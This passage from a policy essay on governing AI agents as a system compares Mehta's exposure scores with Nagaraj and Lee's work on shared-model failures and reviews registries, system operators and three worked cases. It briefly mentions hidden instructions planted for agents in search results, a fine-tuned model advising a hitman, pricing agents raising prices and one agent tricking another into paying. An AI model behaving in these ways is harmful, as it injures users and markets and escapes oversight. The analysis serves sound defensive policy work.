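The agent also scores 0.62 for behaving safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. It therefore has to stop writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools before an outside evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative.

Mehta would also designate *systemically important AI institutions*, modelled on the largest banks. These are companies whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI industry because of their capabilities, their share of computing power or the number of other systems that rely on them. Mehta gives no numerical threshold for the category. Requirements would depend on the company's whole footprint as well as on each model, and would tighten when capabilities across these companies rise unusually fast, like a bank's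 countercyclical buffer.

The formula can miss growth in total exposure, which matters for interacting systems. It measures each model's reach against that of the most widely used model, so if every company doubled its number of users, the total number of people and systems exposed would double but no model's score would change. Training computation is also an incomplete measure of capability. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on the problems.

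Companies would also try to get lower scores without becoming safer, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Mehta considers this the scheme's most important structural weakness and proposes standard tables for assigning the scores, outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

### When monitoring comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee start from the dependence of many agents on one model. In their basic example, each agent causes harm of 0.15 units on average for reasons of its own, and these amounts vary independently. In 3 per cent of periods a fault in the shared model adds one unit of harm for every agent. They measure the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods. With thousands of agents, the independent parts average out to 0.15. The shared fault is present in three-fifths of those worst periods, so the result is

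0.15 + 1 × 3/5 = 0.75

Without the shared fault, it would be close to 0.15. Adding more agents does not lower the 0.75, because every new agent has the same fault.

They then consider harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment that cannot be recalled. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents make such a payment in an ordinary period, but half do when the shared fault occurs. In the worst 5 per cent of periods, the average share is

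0.01 + 0.49 × 3/5 = 0.304

or about 30 per cent of the agents. Monitoring that detects the payments afterwards does not change this figure. Taking the ability to make such payments away from half the agents reduces it to about 16 per cent, and so does moving half of them off the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk of irreversible harm, and that regulators have to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

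This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that monitoring acts only after the irreversible step. A bank that holds every large payment until a person approves it can stop the harm, but Nagaraj and Lee classify such a check as prevention. Their result for real-time monitoring rests on a similar assumption. But a regulator could give monitoring time to work by making many actions temporarily reversible, for example by delaying agents' large payments by an hour. Some actions, such as publishing stolen data, cannot be made reversible in this way.

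The probability of a shared fault is also fixed in the model. If better testing halved it from 3 to 1.5 per cent of periods, the share of agents making irrecoverable payments would fall to about 16 per cent, the same gain as halving dependence on the shared AI model. This supports strict product rules for widely used AI models, but nobody can measure such a rare fault precisely. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and describe estimating the real ones as the main unsolved problem.

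### Can AI have anything like bank capital?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital requirements like those for banks would not work for AI agents. Bank capital works because losses and capital are both amounts of money, so a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises. An AI agent might leak medical records, lose money and break a law, and there is no agreed rate for converting one of these harms into another. Safeguards are not interchangeable either, since hiring more people to review an agent's work does not make its payments easier to reverse. Some harms, such as the leak of medical records, also cannot be undone by anything held in reserve.

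Mehta accepts much of this. AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in a crisis, and companies' safety is harder to verify than their capital. But Mehta's "buffers" are restrictions and extra tests that apply in advance, not reserves that absorb losses. Cutting the research agent off from the software pipeline is the kind of prevention that Nagaraj and Lee recommend, so the two proposals are more similar than the word "buffer" suggests.

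The two proposals differ more on whether a single score can decide which safeguards apply. In Mehta's formula, low reach can offset high autonomy, although capable models always receive a minimum reach score. Nagaraj and Lee would require a barrier against each kind of irreversible harm, whatever the agent's overall score. An agent with only 400 users that could permanently delete a hospital's records would need a barrier even if its exposure was too low for the top tier.

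The proposals also treat a popular model differently. Mehta would make its developer test it more and restrict what it can do, but almost every company could keep using it. Nagaraj and Lee would limit its market share. More testing is easier to introduce and keeps the benefits of a good model, but it leaves every user exposed to any faults the testers miss. A limit on market share protects against unknown faults, but it moves some users to other models.

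### The price of variety

The benefit of variety depends on how many models there are and how good they are. The table extends Nagaraj and Lee's payment example to several models and shows the share of agents that make an irrecoverable payment. It optimistically assumes that the models' faults are independent.

| Models in use | Average over all periods | Average in the worst 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
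| One model | 2.5% | 30% |
| Two equally good models, half the agents on each | 2.5% | 26% |
| The same, but the second model has faults twice as often | 3.2% | 26% |
| Ten equally good models, a tenth of the agents on each | 2.5% | 10% |

A second model helps only a little. Each fault affects half as many agents, but faults occur almost twice as often. If the second model is worse, the average harm rises by 30 per cent, while bad periods become only slightly milder. Ten good models would help much more, but that many may not exist. A smaller developer may have fewer people to test its model and fix its weaknesses. The real benefit is also likely to be smaller than in the table, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

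Even agents with nothing in common can fail together if they influence one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, agents run on unrelated models but copy part of one another's behaviour, and they copy more in a crisis. If each agent passes on a share *λ* of the average harm caused by the others, average harm becomes

0.15 / (1 − *λ*)

This is 0.17 in normal periods, when *λ* is 0.1, and 0.375 in a crisis, when *λ* is 0.6. Requiring different models would not help. Separating the agents into groups that do not influence one another would reduce the harm, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. Even with 16 groups, about a fifth of the extra harm in bad periods remains. Nobody has yet measured whether real agents copy one another more under stress.

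For finance, Nagaraj and Lee suggest limits on concentration and a charge that rises as more firms depend on the same supplier, like the surcharge on the largest banks. A charge is more flexible than a fixed limit, because a company that benefits greatly from the leading model can pay to keep it. A fixed limit could also do harm if a smaller model failed, because its customers might be unable to switch to the leading one if it had already reached its maximum share. Either measure would make much more sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, than for film recommendations.

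### Who could be the system operator?

No candidate could oversee all AI agents as a grid operator oversees its network. Each controls only part of the system.

| Candidate | What it could do in an emergency | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Slow or suspend agents on its own site | What the same agents do elsewhere |
| Payment network | Delay payments and freeze accounts | Harm that involves no payment, and cryptocurrencies |
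| Cloud provider | Shut down agents that run on its computers | Agents that run elsewhere |
| Model developer | Suspend its own model | Agents that run on competitors' models |
| Government coordinator | Warn the others, or order them to act if the law allows it | Anything they do not report |

Marketplaces are the most practical choice for everyday problems because they can see how agents behave towards one another and can make rules a condition of entry. But their interests sometimes differ from the public's, because a marketplace that suspends trading loses its fees. Cloud providers could look for signs of misuse in how customers use their computers, but Goemans and colleagues note that privacy law and customers' contracts restrict this, and that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth. Reid and colleagues find that the open internet has no central authority.

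A government coordinator could combine these partial views. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive companies' reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate them. Neither agency can require companies to report AI incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also warns that a government could misuse a body with so much information, for example to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. The safeguards Mehta proposes include legal limits on how officials may use the data and an expiry date for the body's powers unless the legislature renews them.

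Even with these powers, a coordinator would have a harder job than a grid operator. PJM can tell whether supply and demand are out of balance from a single number, the grid's frequency. No comparable measurement exists for AI agents, so a coordinator would need to combine counts of failed payments, blocked messages and incident reports from companies that record them in different ways. Separate operators for each major marketplace or payment network, with a duty to warn each other, therefore look more achievable in the near future than one operator for everything.

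### What governments and standards bodies have adopted

In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues described the work on agent infrastructure as early-stage. Existing and proposed technical standards let an agent prove whom it acts for, receive limited authority that its owner can withdraw, and show that a user intended a payment. Companies can adopt these standards voluntarily, and Hadfield and colleagues think their identifier scheme could start without a new law or government body. They do not report any country requiring agents to carry identifiers.

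Existing laws cover related problems. The EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could become part of this duty. But the duty protects people, so it does not help when one agent deals with another. Singapore's guidance recommends testing agents together but is voluntary. In finance, authorities in the EU and Britain can supervise important technology suppliers, but Nagaraj and Lee wrote in August that no country had yet applied such rules to a company on the grounds that financial firms' agents depended on its model.

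Some governments are considering letting agents bear legal responsibility themselves instead. Argentina's Congress is debating a bill that would give legal personhood to companies owned by people but run by agents, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Legal personhood might make it easier to sue over a broken contract. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it could also let owners shift their liability to an agent, and point out that existing law can already hold owners responsible.

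Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is too early for many of these measures and that regulators could spread their limited resources too thinly. They reply that waiting until rules for models have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. Some tools are useful to a company without anyone else's cooperation, such as requiring human approval for its agents' riskiest actions or building a way to undo their mistakes. Others, such as identifiers, are useful only once other businesses recognise them.

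## When is product regulation enough, and how far do the comparisons hold?

Product regulation is enough when a product's failures do not spread, its maker can fix them, and other products do not make them worse. Many single-task AI products meet these conditions. Regulators of other AI products can borrow useful tools from the regulation of roads, finance and electricity, but some of those tools need things AI lacks, such as a list of participants or a number that shows when the whole system is in trouble.

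### One maker and one test

A product rule gives inspectors a specific product to examine and a company to hold responsible. If a driverless car ignores stop signs, the authorities can order its manufacturer to fix the fault without first studying the city's traffic.

AI products often have several makers. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that models build on one another's outputs and that companies combine several models and services in one product. The EU AI Act, it says, assumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the companies supplying an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories, so the agent's maker has to get information from them through contracts.

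A law can still name one responsible company, as Britain does for self-driving cars. Victims then know whom to sue, but the company may not be able to prevent the harm. Suppose an AI booking agent uses a rented model and another firm's hotel search service. If the search starts returning pages with hidden instructions for agents, the booking agent's maker may find out only when customers complain.

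Product rules also let an examiner find a fault before anyone is hurt, and a good test can bring a safer product to the public sooner. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, blames Congress for failing to pass national rules for driverless cars in 2017, and notes that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Robotaxis' low crash rates support the general point, but far fewer of those deaths were avoidable. If driverless cars had covered 1 per cent of the distance driven, far more than they did, and cut deaths over that distance by 80 per cent, they would have prevented about 2,200.

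Testing works best when the examiner knows what the product is for. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that the engineers who build a large language model cannot anticipate all its uses, let alone test them. A model's behaviour can also change unexpectedly. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also advised people unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

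A single test can show that an agent is able to do something dangerous, but no number of tests can prove that it isn't. Test results also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers update models almost weekly, so by the end of a six-week examination, the version tested would be about six updates old. Results can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because its surroundings can change. Reid and colleagues imagine a reservation agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it competes with dozens for scarce bookings, and the others have changed their strategies.

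These problems are much smaller for software with one purpose, such as Hadfield's example of a program that distinguishes malignant from benign tumours. Before ChatGPT, most AI was of this kind, and identifiable businesses built it into their products, so existing regulation was adequate. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) similarly urge policymakers to work out which of the past decade's policies still fit before writing new ones for general-purpose AI.

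### Courts and existing law

Courts can deal with a harmful product even if no one foresaw the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes "a defense of doing less", arguing that laws written for a new technology protect established companies and suppress experiments, while the general rules of the common law can adapt to new technologies. According to the law firm Ashurst, Britain's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications all consider that existing law covers AI agents.

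Applying that law may be difficult. The European think tank interface sees no clear way to divide responsibility between developers and users when neither could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A negligence claim requires carelessness, not intent, so The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates the problem when it says tort law traditionally requires a clear link between human intent and the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the path to an injury was new or obscure. On this view, if an agent orders the wrong dose of a drug, its developer could be liable even if nobody could have predicted the exact chain of errors.

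Courts are less helpful when many reasonable actions add up to a harm and no single contributor was decisive. Suppose pricing agents raise the price of petrol in a town by 3 cents a litre. A driver who buys 40 litres a week pays about €62 more a year, and 20,000 such drivers together pay about €1.25 million more. Few people would sue over €62. A group lawsuit would make the claim worth bringing, but the drivers would still have to show that a particular station had broken the law.

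### A model that is dangerous by itself

Some AI risks don't depend on interaction between AI systems. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous if it were the only AI in the world. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of rules for models argue that intervening when a company trains or releases a model can reduce the risks of everything people later do with it. They are right about this kind of danger, and limiting traffic between agents could not replace a safeguard in the model.

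Even after a model has been tested, deciding whether to allow it is hard because the same abilities can be both useful and dangerous. Leicht notes in *AI Is Not A Product* that the knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children could also make it a good instructor for criminals. Medicines regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are greater, so Leicht is too sweeping in objecting that product regulation assesses each harm separately and cannot weigh it against benefits elsewhere. But a drug has a few known uses, while a general-purpose model has too many for anyone to weigh all the harms and benefits.

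Leicht also warns that a company may break product rules and accept the consequences if it feels forced to launch before its rivals. The same pressure would weaken developer-level rules too.

### What can go wrong with system rules

AI developers could use system rules as an excuse for faults in their own products, as carmakers once did with roads and licensing. If one agent tricks another into sending money, the second agent's developer might blame the marketplace for letting the two interact. Lawmakers can prevent this by keeping the developer's duties separate from the marketplace's, just as the 1966 vehicle safety law preserved lawsuits against carmakers.

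System rules can also protect an older industry. In 1865 the railway and horse-drawn carriage lobbies helped bring about Britain's Locomotive Act, which required a man with a red flag to walk in front of any self-propelled vehicle. According to Imbue, the law held back British carmaking for years. It applied however well a vehicle was built, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by fitting better brakes.

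Small firms also object to the cost. If taking part in a joint test costs €200,000 a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with annual sales of €1 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of €2 million. Differing local laws add to the burden. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

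Mehta would tie requirements to a developer's capabilities and footprint, which would spare small and open-source projects. But exempting small firms would leave the same gap that revenue thresholds leave in state AI laws. A marketplace could instead run one test for all its participants. Even if the test cost €2 million, 500 participants splitting the cost equally would pay only €4,000 each.

The most serious objection concerns how much power regulators would have over the whole system. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, sees AI as part of a worldwide ecosystem of computers, networks, data and software rather than a distinct thing to govern. Mueller argues that AI governance, as most people understand it, would require control of chips, cloud providers, the internet and software together. Hadfield replies in effect that governments already regulate electricity, another general-purpose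 technology, both directly and through the devices that use it. However, an authority that monitored AI agents could learn what people write, buy and ask about, while a grid operator mainly needs to know how much electricity they use.

Such an authority would also be hard to staff. The EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of its Code of Practice wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation, has 30 employees for the narrower task of studying mostly what the most advanced models can do as agents. It pays its engineers at least two to three times as much as the AI Office does.

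Hadfield and Clark propose *regulatory markets* as an alternative. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can achieve it. Each company would have to hire one. This would spread regulatory power and bring in private expertise, but regulators competing for customers might be lenient to win them, so the government would have to check their results. Each regulator would also see only its own customers' products. Mehta suggests that a public coordinator could combine the regulators' reports.

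### What product rules leave out

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that a sound model can do harm in an unsafe setting, and wants regulators to examine the organisation that uses it. Regulators would ask what the organisation gains from the model, whether it can handle the risks, whether people can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone watches for new problems. A multinational with lawyers and auditors might use a hiring program safely, while a small recruitment firm might not, yet the EU AI Act puts both uses in the same risk class.

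One of Terren's examples is a hiring program that marked down applicants from women's colleges. A better product test could have found this bias by changing only the name of the college. Terren's example of social media feeds fits the argument better, because a feed that keeps people watching does what the platform wants, even if it also spreads misinformation. But both cases concern one organisation and its product, so rules for that organisation might be enough.

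Leicht gives the example of smartphones and social media. If they have harmed teenagers' mental health, which researchers still dispute, the harm came from the spread of many phones and apps, and no single organisation is to blame. A regulator who examined the first iPhone, or any one app, would have had little reason to stop it.

*Agents in a Tangled Bank* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2025) draws on environmental law and research on groups of agents to argue that AI agents live in an ecosystem of other agents, people and organisms, and that governing them requires system-level rules as well as rules for each agent. Suppose, for example, that a river can absorb 100 kg of a chemical a day, and ten factories each have a permit to release 15 kg. All ten can obey their permits and still put 150 kg into the water. A regulator who starts from the river's limit would allow each factory 10 kg, and would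 have to reduce this to about 9 kg if an eleventh opened.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of the 100 kg would be for AI. Messages per minute might work for a marketplace, but there is no agreed total to use for persuasion or for dependence on one model.

Hadfield proposes that governments set up a way to learn about AI models before writing detailed rules. A developer would register its most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose their size, training data and test results, and what it knows about their risks. The models would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

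A registry like this would support both kinds of regulation. Product examiners would know which models exist, and officials studying the whole market could see what developers had learned about similar models. Suspending a popular model would still be disruptive, and it would work only if buyers learned of it quickly. Hadfield suggests that buyers' software might check the registration each time it uses the model.

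### Comparing AI with the older fields

The table compares the features that make regulation of a whole system possible.

| Feature | Roads | Finance | Power grids | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Registered cars and licensed drivers | Licensed banks, but some funds disclose little | Power stations and large customers with connection agreements | Few registers of models or agents |
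| Shared physical network | Roads | Payment systems and exchanges, but many private contracts | Power lines | Data centres and the internet, with many possible routes |
| Common measure of stress | Queues and journey times | Prices, losses and equity | Frequency and voltage | None |
| Operator with authority | City or state, for its own roads | Central banks, supervisors and exchanges, each for a part | System operator | Platforms, for their own sites |
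| Speed of change | Years for a car, one night for its software | Daily, as firms trade | Years for most equipment | Days or weeks |
| Borders | Mostly local traffic | Worldwide, with some common standards | Regional, sometimes across borders | Worldwide, with few common rules |

Recalls, surcharges for large banks and studies of new grid connections all need a list of participants. Such a list is hard to keep for agents that can copy themselves or merge. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identity, which separates one lasting agent from another. Thin identity would be enough for a lawsuit, but a limit of ten agents per seller would also require thick identity.

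Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for AI agents' credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began to provide free certificates automatically. AI agents could therefore get widely trusted credentials too, although cancelling a credential is difficult if nobody knows who still relies on it.

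The N−1 rule relies partly on the fact that physics determines where electricity goes when a line fails. A version of it could still apply to AI. Suppose three companies each run a third of a country's AI agents. If one fails and its customers switch evenly to the other two, each of those has to handle 50 per cent more work. Regulators could require that much spare computing power, but they could not be sure that the customers would be able to switch.

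Trading halts and countercyclical buffers need a numerical trigger. Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index" based on how fast leading companies' combined exposure scores are rising, which would serve the same purpose as the ratio of lending to national income in bank regulation. But the index would measure rapid progress, so it could stay flat while existing agents jammed a payment system. Nobody can check such a number against past disasters either. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that financial regulators have long records of crises and AI regulators have none. A single marketplace could still set its own trigger, such as a sudden rise in failed payments.

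Someone would also need the authority to order a halt across several platforms. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for losses caused by the interruption. Legislators could settle that question without creating a single operator for all AI.

Other lessons from finance apply less well to AI agents because the agents act so quickly. Large banks must be able to survive for 30 days in a crisis, partly so that governments have time to coordinate. INSEAD Knowledge argued in 2023 that the response to a serious AI crisis should take a day at most. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale. Automatic safeguards can help when people are too slow to react. In power grids, for example, switches isolate a fault within hundredths of a second. But engineers can base the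 switches' settings on a study that stays valid for years, while a study of AI agents may be out of date in weeks.

Finance is a more encouraging precedent for regulating across borders. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards but has no power to supervise banks. National authorities apply the standards, and Mehta suggests the same arrangement for AI. Governments would still have to agree on what to measure.

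Even when none of these features is present, a rule should not make every product react in the same way at the same moment, as the German solar panels show. If a law required all agents to shut down whenever their error rate reached 5 per cent, a fault in a model they share could stop them all at once. Setting different thresholds for different agents, or having them reduce their activity gradually, would avoid this.

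### Four questions for a regulator

A regulator can apply these lessons to a product by asking four questions, a practical version of Simon's test of how strongly the parts of a system affect one another.

1. *Are its failures independent of other products' failures?* The regulator should find out which models and suppliers the products share and whether they have failed at the same time. If they share a weakness, updates may have to be gradual and users may need an alternative.
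2. *Does its output feed another product?* If so, the two need a joint test unless a person reliably checks what passes between them. A common format can also help. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight in plain text, and the agent guesses the departure airport and books business class. A form with empty fields would have made it ask.
3. *Will participants adapt to the rule?* *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes firms that divide their systems into modules to stay below a legal threshold, or spread functions across countries. The regulator should look for the cheapest way to comply without becoming safer.
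4. *Can anyone stop the whole, and at what cost?* One company can stop its own agents, and a platform can suspend those on its site. On the open internet there may be nobody to ask, so the regulator has to restrict dangerous actions in advance.

The answers can change without any change to the product, for example when customers start sending agents to a service built for people.

### A medical image reader

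Suppose 200 hospitals use the same program to find tumours in scans, and each sees five patients with tumours a week. After an update, the program finds 80 per cent of tumours instead of 90, so it misses 100 more a week across all the hospitals. These extra failures are not independent, because the same update caused them. But the errors only add up, because a missed tumour in one hospital does not cause a mistake in another.

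Releasing the update gradually would limit the harm. If only ten hospitals received it for the first four weeks, the program would miss about 40 of their 200 tumours instead of 20. Doctors who also read every scan could notice the difference before the other 190 hospitals installed the update.

Product regulation with gradual updates is enough for a program that looks for tumours in scans. Its output goes to a doctor, tumours do not change in response to a test, and hospitals can switch the program off as long as they still have enough doctors to read the scans. The manufacturer might tune the program to the test, so the examiner should keep the test images secret. Product regulation would no longer be enough if the program sent its results straight to another AI that ordered treatment.

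### A pricing agent

Pricing agents may produce no failures for a regulator to count. Each agent uses its rivals' prices as input, and prices can rise while every agent does what its owner wants. Certification would catch some agents, but the regulator also needs to watch the market.

A rule could limit how often a seller may change its price. In the two-firm market described earlier, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price earns an extra 7 per round until its rival responds. If the rival has to wait ten rounds, the firm gains 70. Slower reactions therefore make price cuts more attractive. Sellers might get around the limit by listing the same goods under several names, so it should apply to the owner.

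An online marketplace could enforce such a limit, but petrol stations in a town have no common operator. A competition authority could instead compare the stations' margins before and after the last one adopts pricing software. It could focus on places with few sellers, because patient agents kept prices highest in the experiments with few sellers.

### A widely used coding agent

A company that uses a coding agent can limit which files the agent changes and have people review its work. Reid and colleagues therefore class such agents as systems that one organisation can govern. But the code often leaves the company, and other people's agents may read it and build on it.

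Suppose the agent works on two million programs and writes the same insecure login page in one of every thousand. Then 2,000 programs share one flaw. An attacker who finds it once can look for it in other programs, whereas finding 2,000 different flaws would take far more work. Attackers also adapt, so passing last year's security test is weak evidence of security against this year's attacks.

The agent needs product tests for insecure code, and its developer should have to report flaws discovered after release. Neither measure would repair the 2,000 programs, and withdrawing the agent would not remove the code it has already written. Companies would need to record which version of the agent wrote which code so that the developer could warn the right owners. Suspending the agent would prevent new copies of the flaw, but it could leave thousands of companies unable to make repairs quickly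 unless they had already practised working with another agent or without one.
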